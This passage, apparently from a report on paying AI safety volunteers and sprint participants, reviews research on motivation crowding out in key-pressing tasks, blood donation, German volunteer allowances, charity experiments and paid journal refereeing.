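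Before seeing this result, 208 economists and psychologists forecast the scores. On average they expected 12 percent crowding out from the very small bonus, their largest error on any version. Forecasts varied a good deal between individuals but little between behavioural economists, psychologists and other economists. Fairly small experiments had evidently convinced many specialists of the rule.

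Other versions used no personal bonus. Adding a sentence that compared workers with others, or told them that the task mattered, raised scores by 15 to 21 percent, less than the 2 cents did. DellaVigna and Pope also offered some workers a chance of a larger sum. These workers put in less effort than those guaranteed the amount that the chance was worth on average. This result is relevant to sprint prizes, which are also uncertain, although a prize for the best report depends on merit as well as luck.

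Three years later, DellaVigna and Pope (2019) reran 15 of the 18 versions in *Stability of Experimental Results*. The ranking of the versions by average score hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.91 between the old and new rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and sampling noise alone would have lowered it to about 0.94. The order was also almost the same for men and women, for older and younger workers, and for more and less educated ones. It changed more when workers transcribed old military conscription cards instead of pressing keys (a correlation of 0.59), mainly because output on that task was much noisier. A correlation across 15 versions shows that the experiment as a whole is reliable, but it does not confirm the 24 percent figure for one of them.

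These workers are a poor match for volunteers, however. They had come to earn money, and the task was pointless apart from the pay. Many jobs on the site also pay in cents, so a tiny bonus probably seemed normal to them rather than insulting. They may also have had less intrinsic motivation to lose. By the same formula as in the earlier example, the small payment that took the volunteer from 10 units down to 8 would take someone who starts with 1 unit up to 1.7. A payment could therefore crowd out motivation at the same rate in both groups and still raise the online workers' effort.

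That argument is limited, because the online workers did have some motivation to lose. Those offered no bonus still scored about 70 percent as much as those paid the highest rate, although they would have received their dollar for doing much less. A sense of obligation or a wish to do well must have kept them pressing keys, and the 2 cents did not obviously weaken that motivation.

The instructions also differed. DellaVigna and Pope told the workers without a bonus that their score would not affect their payment, whereas the unpaid Haifa students heard nothing about payment per answer. If mentioning money makes people see a task as commercial, all the online workers already saw it that way and had no goodwill for the small bonus to reduce.

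### From favour to trade

*Effort for Payment* (Heyman and Ariely, 2004) turned this idea into a theory of two markets. In a money market, people match their effort to the pay, so low pay gets low effort. In a social market, they help out of goodwill and work hard whatever they receive. Cash puts people in the money market, while a gift such as sweets keeps them in the social one unless the giver mentions its price. Under this theory, a small cash payment is the worst choice because it replaces goodwill with low pay.

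The statistics behind the theory are in doubt. In *Expression of Concern* (2021), the journal's editor, Patricia Bauer, and Ariely warned readers that 13 reported test results did not match their p-values. Six of these results were no longer significant when recalculated, including the finding that people put in less effort for low pay than for none, where the p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.081. Ariely could not find the original data, so nobody can resolve the discrepancies.

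Mislabeling may explain much of this. Five of the six p-values are correct if the paper reported *t* statistics as *F* statistics. The p-value for low pay against no pay doesn't match under either label, although the result would still be significant if the statistic were a *t*. Even so, that experiment had only 90 participants across five conditions, too few to support a general theory.

*Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash* (Imada, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first of Heyman and Ariely's experiments. Participants imagined someone who needed help loading a sofa into a van, and rated from 1 to 11 how likely an average person was to help. In one study, 2,203 Americans each saw one version of the story. The average rating was 6.15 when the story did not mention payment, 3.63 when the payment was 50 cents, and 7.15 when it was $5. This matches the rule's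 prediction, and the drop at 50 cents was larger than in the original experiment.

In another study, 999 British participants saw every version, starting with the one that did not mention payment. This time they rated help slightly more likely for 50 cents (5.35) than for nothing (5.15). Imada and colleagues suggest that 50 cents looks better when people can compare it with zero, though participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

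This contrast might explain why Gneezy and Rustichini's student employers chose so badly. They were choosing between paying a tenth of a shekel and paying nothing, and a tenth of a shekel looks better than nothing. Their partners saw only the tenth of a shekel. Similarly, an organiser may compare a $10 voucher with no voucher, but a volunteer who reads the announcement sees only the $10 voucher.

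The other ratings weaken the idea of two separate markets. In the first study, a chocolate bar got 5.14 and a box of chocolates 6.31, so the value of a gift also mattered, though less than the value of cash. Stating the price of the chocolate made little difference. Telling people there would be no payment lowered the rating only to 5.78, which was not significantly different from the rating when payment wasn't mentioned. Mentioning money therefore seems to do little harm, and the 50 cents probably lowered the rating mostly because it was so small. This fits the idea that people felt insulted by the offer better than the idea that money switched them from one market to the other.

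All of these ratings are guesses about what other people would do. The student employers and the 208 experts also guessed, and both groups were wrong about small payments, in opposite directions. The evidence from charitable giving is somewhat firmer. Chao (2017) reported in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* that incentives can put donors off, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the result in 2024 as part of a project that repeated online experiments. But giving money usually takes a minute and a volunteer project can take months, so a donor's reaction is weak evidence of whether a volunteer would persist.

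### The most motivated have more to lose

If payment crowds out motivation, it should do so most in people who start with a lot of it. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, tested this by measuring the effort of members of the general public on a task before, during and after an incentive. While the incentive lasted, low pay worked as well as high pay on average. But high pay strongly crowded out the motivation of people who were highly motivated at the start. Neither low nor high pay crowded out motivation in people who started with little. Giving the money to a charity instead neither raised performance nor crowded out motivation.

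This differs from the Israeli collectors' results, where the small payment was the harmful one. In the earlier formula, the collectors' results suggest that any payment at all causes a loss (*c* below zero), while Dorner and Lancsar's results suggest a loss that grows with the payment (*m* below zero), at least among the keenest. An organiser would need to know which applies, because raising the pay solves the first problem and makes the second worse.

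*Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) reports an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian organisation. They chose to put in more effort at every rate of pay when the project matched their own sense of mission, with some crowding out when pay was high. The economist Dirk Sliwka reports a field experiment that halved gig workers' sales commission. After the cut, workers with less intrinsic motivation performed worse, while those with more performed better.

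*High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* (Huffman and Bognanno, 2018) examines what happens after a generous bonus ends. A start-up had hired 39 people at $18 an hour to persuade visitors at a street festival to sign up by text message. For one hour, 20 workers could earn an extra $5 per sign-up, and they knew from the start that the offer would last only that long. The other 19 worked in a different part of the festival and never heard of the offer.

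Before the bonus, the group that would receive it averaged roughly 2.8 sign-ups per person, and the other group averaged 3.6. During the bonus hour, the bonus group rose to about 6.7, while the other stayed at 3.6. In the next hour, which included a half-hour break for everyone, the groups were level. In the last two hours, the bonus group fell to about 0.5 and 0.4 sign-ups, compared with 2.1 and 1.2 for the other group. From the start of the bonus to the end of the day, the bonus group averaged about 9 sign-ups per person, against 8.5 in the other group. Since the bonus group had been slower to begin with, the bonus probably added more sign-ups than that difference suggests, but the start-up clearly lost part of the gain in the later slump.

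Tiredness is the obvious alternative explanation, but Huffman and Bognanno found no significant difference in how tired the two groups had felt, based on a later questionnaire that 34 of the workers completed. The slump also came after the break rather than before it, which would be odd if tiredness were the cause. Goswami's arithmetic workers, by contrast, slackened immediately and recovered within a few choices. Some festival workers said the bonus had reduced their motivation, though a minority said it had increased it. The slump was strongest among the most conscientious workers.

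With so few workers, the personality result is only tentative. The two groups also worked on different blocks, so a change in the crowd late in the afternoon could have looked like a loss of motivation. Huffman and Bognanno mention another possibility, that workers eased off once they felt they had done enough to earn their day's wages. The result would be much the same for an organiser, because a volunteer who works twice as hard during a prize weekend may feel that they have done their share for the season.

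### Does the rule hold?

The table shows how much more or less people produced with a small or a larger payment than with no payment for output.

| Experiment | Smallest payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Charity collection, Gneezy and Rustichini | −36% (1% of takings) | −8% (10% of takings) |
| Entrance test, Gneezy and Rustichini | −19% (0.1 shekel) | +22% (1 shekel) |
| Reasoning puzzles, Dessí and Rustichini | +1% (1 cent) | +7% (€1, no attendance fee) |
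| Key pressing, DellaVigna and Pope | +24% (0.1 cent per 100 points) | +33% (1 cent per 100 points) |

The rule does not hold in general. A payment of about 2 cents raised effort in by far the largest experiment, and 1 cent per answer made no difference in Toulouse. The two drops in effort came from the smaller and older experiments, and neither is statistically reliable.

The rule is harder to dismiss for volunteers, because only the charity collectors were doing unpaid work for a cause. Everyone else in the table was already receiving money in some form, except possibly students who attended in the hope of it. The charity experiment is therefore the most relevant, but it is also one of the weakest, and nobody has run a study as large as DellaVigna and Pope's with unpaid volunteers.

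Even if the collectors' results are right, they support only half of the rule. The smaller payment lowered collections, but the larger one did not raise them above the unpaid level. If collections kept rising beyond 10 percent at the same rate as between 1 and 10 percent, a pair would have needed a payment of nearly 13 percent to match the unpaid pairs. A charity that paid the 10 percent from the collections would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, compared with 239 from unpaid pairs. For these students, "don't pay at all" was the better advice, and the experiment did not establish how much would have been enough.

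The advice to "pay enough" also leaves out later effects. The festival bonus was enough to raise output for an hour, and high pay worked in Dorner and Lancsar's experiment while it lasted. The losses appeared after the money stopped, and in Dorner and Lancsar's experiment they occurred among the keenest participants, the people a volunteer programme most needs to keep.

Sprint prizes do not fit neatly into either half of the rule. Apart Research's prize pool came to less than $4 per participant, but each participant is offered a chance to win several hundred dollars, which few would find insulting. If small rewards do harm by insulting people, giving every participant a $5 voucher is riskier than offering a prize of the same total cost. But a prominent cash prize could also do harm if the problem is that people start to think of the work as a trade. Imada and colleagues' ratings support the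 insult explanation, but they concern a hypothetical scenario about a sofa.

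## Payments to blood donors and regular volunteers

The belief that payment can harm a good cause owes much to *The Gift Relationship*, a 1970 book by the British social scientist Richard Titmuss. It compared the United States, which paid many of its blood donors, with Britain, which paid none. Titmuss argued that paid donors had a reason to hide illnesses, so their blood would be less safe. He also thought that paid blood would cost more, because of waste and administration, and that a market in blood would limit people's freedom to give to strangers.

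According to Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, Titmuss never predicted that payment would reduce the amount of blood people give, though later writers often also credit him with that claim. He cited a survey of paid donors in the Soviet Union, in which only 72 percent said they would keep donating if the payments stopped, and only half would donate as often. Those figures alone aren't enough to establish crowding out, because some of the donors who didn't say they would continue may have started only for the money, which would be sorting.

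### Kronor, gift cards and days off

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) tested the claim about quantity with 262 students at Gothenburg University who had not given blood before. Sweden requires new donors to pass a health examination. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group heard nothing about money. The second could earn 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the examination. The third could earn the same amount and either keep it or give it to a children's cancer charity.

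| Offer | All who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% | about a third |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% | about a third |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give away | 44% | 53% | about a third |

The overall drop from 43 to 33 percent is not statistically significant. With about 87 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. The drop among women is significant at the 5 percent level, but not after adjusting for differences between faculties (p = 0.062). Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare women with men, and splitting a small sample after the fact makes a chance finding more likely. Niza and colleagues point out that larger studies did not find the same difference between the sexes. Organisers therefore have little reason to expect one.

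The charity option brought participation back to the unpaid level but no higher. About three quarters of the students who agreed under that offer donated the payment. On these figures, an organiser who lets people donate their payment avoids the drop in participation caused by paying them, but spends 50 kronor per person for the same turnout as offering no payment.

The students were also unusual in that they had already received two lottery tickets worth 50 kronor for coming and knew that the study was about attitudes to blood donation. The examination seems a reasonable stand-in for donating, because 78 percent of the suitable people examined in those sessions, most of them from the experiment, gave blood within a year.

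*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012), a study conducted with the American Red Cross, combined records from nearly 14,000 blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards raised donations, and more valuable rewards raised them further, without increasing the share of would-be donors who were ineligible. However, a substantial part of the increase came from donors who skipped a neighbouring drive that offered no reward.

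Suppose gift cards bring 20 extra donors to a blood drive, but 8 of them would otherwise have donated in the next town. The organiser counts 20 extra donors, but the blood supply gains only 12. A sprint prize could mislead its organiser in the same way if it raises attendance by drawing people from another sprint or from a project they had promised to finish that weekend.

In the experiment described in *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same team offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. Even the $5 cards increased donations, contrary to the rule that small payments backfire, and larger cards increased them more. Some donors merely changed when or where they gave blood. Others had not received the offer but apparently heard about it from people who had. The team found no long-term effects.

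*Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), an earlier version of that work, described a trial with nearly 100,000 people, some of whom received a surprise reward. These people were less likely to donate afterwards than people who had received nothing, whereas the surprise award in the nursery school did no harm. The published version reports no long-term effects, so the finding is a weak reason to avoid surprise rewards, but it suggests that surprise alone may not make a reward safe.

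Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised studies, including the Swedish and gift card experiments, and found no significant effect of rewards on whether people donated. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with a reward, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. If 10 percent of people would donate unpaid, about 12 percent would donate with a reward, with an interval from 9 to 15 percent. Niza and colleagues read this as support for Titmuss's view that rewards are inefficient, since they cost money without clearly producing more blood. But because the interval includes a rise of half, the result is poor evidence that rewards do nothing and better evidence that they don't cause a large fall in donations.

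In one study that they could not pool, offering lottery tickets raised the likelihood of donating by an estimated 9 percent among people who had rarely donated, but made no difference among frequent donors. A similar split between newcomers and regulars appeared in the company gym experiment.

The Swedish and American results may differ because of how the studies were run. In IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, Lacetera argues that most studies finding harm relied on people who knew researchers were observing them, or who only said what they would do. Such people may hide their interest in money. For instance, donors in an Italian town told researchers that they would stop giving if they received €10 in cash, but would continue for a voucher of the same value. Lacetera's own trials are part of the evidence for the view the article defends, but its point about hypothetical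 answers is sound. Lacetera's argument applies only partly to the Swedish students, who knew they were in a study but made a real choice.

The rewards also differed. The American donors mostly received gifts rather than cash, and were probably used to them at blood drives. Many ordinary Red Cross rewards also go to everyone who comes, including people the nurses turn away. A familiar gift seems more like thanks than payment. Prizes are a normal part of hackathons, so participants who have attended a few may find a sprint prize similarly unremarkable.

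Finally, a reward can create a habit that outlasts it. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) studied an Italian law that gives employees who donate blood a paid day off work. Donors who lost the right to the day off kept donating more often than before. Some had presumably retired or left a job, and their extra free time may explain part of this. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of motivation. The day off was also expensive because it went to everyone eligible, including those who would have donated anyway, and Lacetera doubts that the extra blood justified the cost.

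### How a visible payment can spoil a good impression

Mellström and Johannesson suggest that image motivation explains why the two paid offers in Gothenburg had different effects. People want to look generous, and the charity option let them take part without seeming to do it for the money. A weaker wish to help does not easily explain the difference on its own, because students offered only the 50 kronor could also have given it to charity later.

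Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), turned this idea into a mathematical model. In simplified notation, a person gets

(*v* + *k* × *p*) × *a* − *C*(*a*) + *x* × (*s* × *V* − *t* × *K*)

from taking part, where:

- *a* is how much the person does, for example 1 for joining a sprint and 0 for staying at home;
- *v* is how much the person values helping;
- *p* is the payment, and *k* is how much the person values money;
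- *C*(*a*) is the cost in time and effort;
- *V* and *K* are other people's estimates of *v* and *k*, which they base on what the person did and what it paid;
- *s* is how much the person wants to look generous, and *t* how much they want to avoid looking greedy;
- *x* is how visible the choice is.

The payment adds *k* × *p* directly, as in standard economics. It also changes *V* and *K*, because onlookers know that some people come for the money.

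Suppose that joining a sprint takes everyone 9 units of effort, and that staying away doesn't affect anyone's image. Ten devoted volunteers value helping at 10, and ten moderate ones value it at 6. All twenty have a *k* of 1. Five other people don't value helping at all, but have a *k* of 10. Everyone can see who joins, so *x* is 1, and *s* and *t* are both 0.5.

Without a payment, the five stay away. Onlookers estimate that the average participant has a *v* of 8 and a *k* of 1. A moderate volunteer gets 6 − 9 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than zero, so all twenty volunteers join.

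The organiser then announces a payment of 1. The five value this at 10 and sign up. Among the 25 participants, the average *v* falls to 6.4 and the average *k* rises to 2.8. A moderate volunteer now gets 6 + 1 − 9 + 0.5 × 6.4 − 0.5 × 2.8 = −0.2 and stays at home. Only the ten devoted volunteers and the five newcomers attend, so the payment has reduced attendance from 20 to 15. A payment of 2 would bring the moderate volunteers back, provided it attracted no more newcomers.

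If nobody could see who joined, *x* would be 0. Only the ten devoted volunteers would come without pay, and the payment would bring in the five newcomers. So the payment raises attendance from 10 to 15 when joining is private, but lowers it from 20 to 15 when joining is public.

Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier looked for this kind of difference in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants pressed keys to earn donations for a charity, some in private and others in front of people, and some also earned money for themselves. The money did less to increase effort in public than in private, as the model predicts. The doubts about Heyman and Ariely's statistics concern a different paper with different data, so they are not evidence against this one. A simpler possible explanation for the result is that people who are already working hard because others are watching have less room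 to increase their effort for money.

The Swedish experiment provides some indirect support. Students who said no left the room, while those who said yes stayed and then took the bus together, so classmates could see their choices. None of the paid students refused the 50 kronor, although refusing would have been an easy way to look unselfish. Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for this, because turning down a reward can look like showing off. However, none of the students who declined the paid offer mentioned the money when they explained why. Mellström and Johannesson reply that people would be unlikely to admit caring about their image.

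Keeping a payment private may not remove the problem entirely because, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, people also judge themselves by what they do. But their model gives less reason to worry about a prize for the best report than about a fee for everyone. Participants in a research sprint want to look capable as well as generous, and winning a prize shows ability in a way that receiving a flat fee doesn't.

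### Conference helpers and card makers

Studies of donated time are closer to AI safety volunteering than studies of donated blood, but most of them are weaker.

Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette's *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* (1999) used a Swiss survey to compare volunteers' hours with their payments. Paid volunteers worked fewer hours than unpaid ones, but among those who were paid, larger sums went with more hours. This pattern would be expected if being paid at all reduces motivation. In a German survey, paid volunteers worked somewhat more hours than unpaid ones. Neither comparison can show the effect of payment, because the results may also depend on which tasks organisations pay for. Paying mostly for tasks that nobody wants to spend long on would produce a negative correlation, and paying mostly for demanding tasks would produce a positive one, whatever the effect on motivation.

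In *How to Hire Helpers?* (2016), Julian Conrads and colleagues describe an experiment in which they invited students to help at a conference and varied the reward. Small payments did no better than simply asking for volunteers or offering a certificate, and sometimes did worse. Students offered larger payments were willing to work many hours. Surprisingly, waiving the conference fee for helpers sharply reduced the hours they offered, perhaps because it made a request for help seem like a poor exchange. The experiment measured only the hours students offered for a single event, so it provides little evidence about who would have come back the next year.

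A later field experiment offered volunteers no money. Kinderherzhilfe, a German charity for children with heart problems, invited volunteers to a one-off event, and 190 people came, mostly students. They spent 45 minutes colouring greeting cards for the charity to sell. Some were told that they could later use an anonymous number to look up how much their own cards had sold for. Others could vote on how the charity would spend the proceeds, for example on toys for a hospital ward or a family holiday. The rest received neither offer.

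The promise of feedback raised the number of cards per person by 36.5 percent, and the vote raised it by 44.6 percent, with no significant change in quality. These increases fit self-determination theory, since feedback supports a sense of competence and a vote supports autonomy. Both offers worked especially well on people who did not enjoy colouring, which suggests that people who find a task dull can still work hard at it once they see a clearer link to its purpose. The organiser of a sprint could copy either offer cheaply, for instance by telling each team who read their report and what the reader did with it.

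But nobody at the event could earn money, so the experiment can't show that feedback or a vote works better than pay. It also ended after 45 minutes, so colouring more cards is evidence of effort rather than persistence.

### A raise for German volunteers

The best recent evidence on persistence comes from *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers* (Tassi and Voorintholt, 2026). German organisations may pay volunteers a small tax-free allowance. In 2013, the government raised the annual limit for sports coaches and other volunteer instructors from €2,100 to €2,400 to encourage volunteering. By law, they can spend at most a third of full-time hours on this work. An instructor who worked the maximum hours for the maximum allowance earned €3.75 an hour, less than half the minimum wage introduced in 2015.

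Organisations decide what to pay, and many pay exactly the limit. Tassi and Voorintholt therefore compared two groups of instructors. Those who had been receiving €2,100 could now get a raise without losing the tax exemption. The change made little difference to those receiving €1,000 to €2,000, who had already been below the old limit. If a raise helps retain volunteers, the €2,100 group should have become less likely to leave after 2013, relative to the other group.

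The data came from a random 5 percent of German tax returns, covering volunteer allowances from 2007 to 2018. Tassi and Voorintholt estimated the hazard rate, the chance that a volunteer still active in a given year stops at the end of it. This measure is useful because someone in their fifth year may be less likely to leave than a beginner, whatever the pay.

After the reform, the hazard rate for leaving rose in the top group by a factor of about 1.10 relative to the other group, which was not significantly different from no change (a factor of 1). The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.95 to 1.29. The raise might therefore have reduced departures by about 5 percent or increased them by about 29 percent, but it is unlikely to have improved retention much.

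Tassi and Voorintholt checked the result in many ways. Volunteers in the lower group tended to have shorter spells, so those still there after 2013 might have been unusually loyal. Repeating the comparison around earlier dates, when nothing had changed, suggested that this was not distorting the result. A model that compared different spells of the same person gave a factor of 0.94, which was again not significant. The main exception was a simple model of 2012 and 2013 alone, which found significantly more departures in the top group after the raise. This hints at harm, but the effect did not last in the longer data.

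The raise had no clear effect on donations or on earnings from ordinary work either. Tax returns don't record hours worked, so Tassi and Voorintholt used a separate national survey and found no sign that better-paid volunteers had started working more.

Over 70 percent of people at the old limit received more money, so the effect on them could be somewhat larger than the group average. Even for them the raise was small, since €300 a year comes to 47 cents an hour at the maximum hours.

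#### From something to more

The German result is about volunteers who were already being paid, so it provides little evidence about the effect of paying people who had been working for nothing. In the earlier worked example, a volunteer has 10 units of motivation without pay, 8 with a payment of 1, and 9 with a payment of 2. A researcher who observed only the increase in payment from 1 to 2 would see motivation rise and miss the larger drop caused by introducing payment.

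More generally, in the formula from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the loss from being paid at all, *B* × *c*, is the same before and after a raise, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Each extra unit of payment adds 1 unit of motivation directly and changes the volunteer's own motivation by *B* × *m*. A raise therefore has no effect when these two cancel out, whether the first payment did great harm or none. A raise would also seem to have no effect if the sum was too small for anyone to care about.

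Sorting also hides the effect of moving from no pay to some pay. The tax records included only people who had accepted an allowance. A coach who disliked the idea of being paid could have left years before the reform or never taken a paid position.

In *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, Dallmeyer, Breuer and Feiler (2024) compared paid and unpaid volunteers at German sports clubs, matching those who looked alike in other respects. They concluded that payment appeared to increase hours, recruitment and retention. Organisers of unpaid work need this comparison, but matching only accounts for differences that the researchers measured, and a club may well choose to pay the coaches it most wants to keep.

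The tax records show that such comparisons can mislead. Volunteers on the maximum allowance were about 30 percent less likely to stop in any given year than those who received less, but when the maximum rose, the volunteers who stood to benefit did not stay any longer. The sports club study could still be right, but on its own it is not a good reason to expect that paying volunteers will keep them.

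### Giving beyond the paid part

An organiser might pay for some of a volunteer's work and hope the volunteer will do more without pay. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the unpaid part suffers, using an experiment in rural Senegal. They asked 2,058 villagers to divide money between themselves and a local organisation, such as a school or health centre. In one version, each person started with 1,200 CFA francs, about $2. In the other, each person started with 1,000 francs and received another 200 for themselves if they gave away at least 200.

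Someone who gives 400 francs ends up with 800 in either version; with the bonus, the calculation is 1,000 − 400 + 200 = 800. The bonus therefore gives this person no financial reason to change their donation. If they give less with the bonus, it seems to have reduced the satisfaction they get from giving, even from the part of the donation that earns nothing extra.

People who gave more than the threshold without a bonus gave 13 percent less on average when offered one. The drop was larger among more generous and wealthier people, much as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would predict. It was also concentrated among those who were offered the bonus after they had already given without one. Lancker and colleagues warn against introducing payments where people already contribute voluntarily, as most AI safety volunteers do.

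The fall has other possible explanations. Someone who always gives half of the money in front of them would give 600 francs in one version and 500 in the other, a drop of 17 percent without any loss of motivation. That habit alone would not make the order matter. But if people also tended to give less in the second round, the two tendencies would add up when the bonus came second and partly cancel when it came first. Each person played only two rounds, so the design cannot fully separate these possibilities. The interviewers also seem to have skipped some of the coin tosses meant to set the order, since 69 percent of people played the version without a bonus first.

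Outsiders could not see these donations, so a wish to impress other people is unlikely to explain any drop in generosity. If the bonus did reduce generosity, it probably did so by changing how people saw themselves or what they thought the donation meant.

Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people whether they would accept an electric shock in return for a donation to a charity of their choice. The donation ranged from nothing to $20, and the strength of the shock varied with each person's tolerance. In one of the two phases, participants could also earn up to $10 for themselves.

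Payment made people more willing to accept a shock overall, but once they could earn money, the size of the charity's donation had less influence on their choices. A $2 payment sometimes didn't raise acceptance above the level in the unpaid phase, while $10 clearly did. Steward and colleagues describe the result as crowding out of responsiveness to the donation rather than of participation. Part of the drop in responsiveness may have occurred because people accepted about 81 percent of the offers that included any money, which left few refusals for a larger donation to change.

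If the same thing happened in a sprint, a prize might make participants care more about which topic was likely to win and less about which would do the most good, without reducing attendance.

Some offers in the paid phase carried a payment of $0, so they were identical to offers in the unpaid phase, but people were generally less willing to accept them. An offer of nothing probably looks worse among offers of $4 or $10 than when nobody is being paid, just as 50 cents looked better to people who could compare it with zero. With only 31 participants, this result is tentative, but it suggests a risk in offering cash for only some tracks of a sprint. The unpaid tracks could lose volunteers who would have joined if the organiser had never mentioned money.

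## Payments to journal referees

Refereeing for an academic journal is closer to AI safety research than giving blood or colouring cards is, because it takes more expertise. An editor asks an expert to read a manuscript, look for errors and recommend whether to publish it. The work takes hours of skilled attention, most journals don't pay for it, and a careless report is of little use.

Referees act partly from duty and partly from interest in the subject, as many AI safety volunteers do. But in a survey cited in *The present and future of peer review* (2025), 41 percent of researchers gave "reviewing is part of my job" as a reason for doing it. Most referees also draw an academic salary, whereas a volunteer at a weekend sprint gives up free time and may be hoping for a first job in the field. Referees may therefore have a weaker sense of sacrifice for a payment to undermine.

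### A gift card for meeting the deadline

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, describe an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned each referee to one of four groups, and the editors chose whom to invite without knowing which group each referee was in. One group had six weeks to report and another had four. A third had four weeks and would receive a $100 Amazon gift card for meeting the deadline. Referees in the last group had six weeks and were told in the invitation that the journal would post referees' turnaround times online, by name, at the end of the year. Everyone who had not yet reported got a reminder a week before the deadline.

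The table covers the 2,423 invitations that the journal sent while the gift card was on offer.

| Group | Accepted the invitation | Median days to report | Editor followed the advice | Median words in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 67.6% | 47.8 | 77.9% | 877 |
| Six weeks, times made public | 61.1% | 45.9 | 76.2% | 757 |
| Four weeks | 64.1% | 35.5 | 77.5% | 864 |
| Four weeks and $100 | 72.0% | 27.5 | 76.2% | 786 |

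Compared with the four-week deadline alone, adding the gift card raised the share of referees who agreed to review by 8 percentage points (p = 0.010) and cut the median review time by 8 days. Shortening the deadline had already saved 12 days at no cost, even though referees faced no penalty for missing it.

The money changed how referees behaved, rather than just attracting faster ones. The referees who accepted in the paid group had been no faster than the others before the experiment. Chetty and colleagues also tried a worst case, in which all the extra people who accepted because of the money were the fastest in the group. Without them, 61 percent of the paid group would still have reported within 28 days, compared with 36 percent of the four-week group. Nearly half of the paid group's reports arrived in the week between the reminder and the deadline.

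#### Speed and quality

The card rewarded punctuality, so referees could have earned it with a hasty report. Paid referees did write about 9 percent less than unpaid referees with the same deadline, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Editors followed the advice of both groups about equally often.

Neither measure is very sensitive to quality. A shorter report may be more concise. An editor who trusts referees will follow a careless recommendation as readily as a careful one, and a referee can reach the right verdict while missing errors that the author could have fixed. The figures also allow for a drop of up to 7 percentage points in how often editors followed paid referees' advice. The experiment is good evidence that paying for speed didn't ruin the reports, but a moderate loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

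#### Who cared about publicity

Referees reacted to public posting much as crowding theory predicts they would react to money. The share who agreed to review fell by 6.5 percentage points, and one referee withdrew from a review, writing that they would have been happy to report on time under a different policy. The posting would count as controlling under self-determination theory.

Among those who accepted, the posting mainly affected tenured professors. Their median time fell from 50.4 to 46.8 days, while untenured referees' median barely changed (45.9 to 45.5). Chetty and colleagues suggest that untenured referees already worry about their reputation with editors, who are often senior in their field. Most newcomers to AI safety are in a similar position, so publishing their turnaround times might add little to the pressure they already feel.

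Tenured professors have secure, well-paid jobs, but the $100 card evidently still mattered to them. Compared with the four-week deadline alone, it cut the median review time by 16 days among tenured referees and by only 4 among untenured ones, most of whom were already close to the deadline. These medians suggest a different conclusion from that of Chetty and colleagues, who also describe tenured professors as less responsive to cash because 58 percent of them met the paid deadline, against 78 percent of untenured referees.

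### After the gift cards stopped

In May 2011, Chetty and colleagues stopped offering that group the $100 card but kept its four-week deadline for almost six months. If payment had eroded these referees' motivation, they should have become slower than referees who had only ever had the deadline. They met the deadline less often than when they were paid for it, but they were no slower than the comparison group.

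If anything, the formerly paid referees were a little faster. At any given time, they were about 1.2 times as likely to submit a report that was still due (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.97 to 1.5). Almost half of the referees who accepted in this period had not been invited while the card was on offer, so payment could not have harmed their motivation. Even if the whole effect came from the others, the interval would rule out a slowdown of more than about 6 percent among them.

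The evidence on whether referees came back is weaker. After the payments ended, the formerly paid group accepted 64.1 percent of invitations and the four-week group 65.4 percent. But the journal sent only 974 invitations in those months, or about 240 per group if they were evenly split, so the true difference could be nearly 9 points larger or smaller than the observed one. This comparison could therefore have missed a loss that would be serious for a volunteer programme, such as an extra tenth of its returning members.

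The experiment also did not test payment over a long period. Three quarters of the referees who agreed to review while the card was on offer did only one review in that time, so most of the paid group could have earned at most one card.

The result still differs from Deci's puzzle experiment, in which students lost some interest once the money stopped. Several features of the offer may help explain the difference. The invitation called the card "a token of appreciation", which sounds more like thanks than wages. Authors never learn who refereed their paper, so few people could have suspected a referee of refereeing for the money. When the offer ended, the invitations stopped mentioning it, whereas Deci's students heard that the budget had run out.

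This is the most relevant evidence on what happens when skilled volunteers stop receiving a small payment. It gives little reason to fear that one gift card will do lasting harm, but it comes from a single journal in a field whose members may be unusually comfortable with incentives.

### Paying in alternate fortnights

*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, a journal about intensive care. The researchers divided the six months from September 2023 into two-week blocks, which alternated between offering $250 for a review in every invitation and not mentioning money.

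Of the 414 paid invitations, 49.8 percent led to a completed review, compared with 42.2 percent of the 301 unpaid ones (p = 0.04). Part of the gain came from a higher acceptance rate (52.7 against 47.8 percent), although that difference alone was not significant. The rest came from reviewers being more likely to deliver a report once they had accepted (about 94 percent for paid invitations and 88 percent for unpaid ones). The median time fell by only a day, from 12 days to 11, but this payment had no deadline attached.

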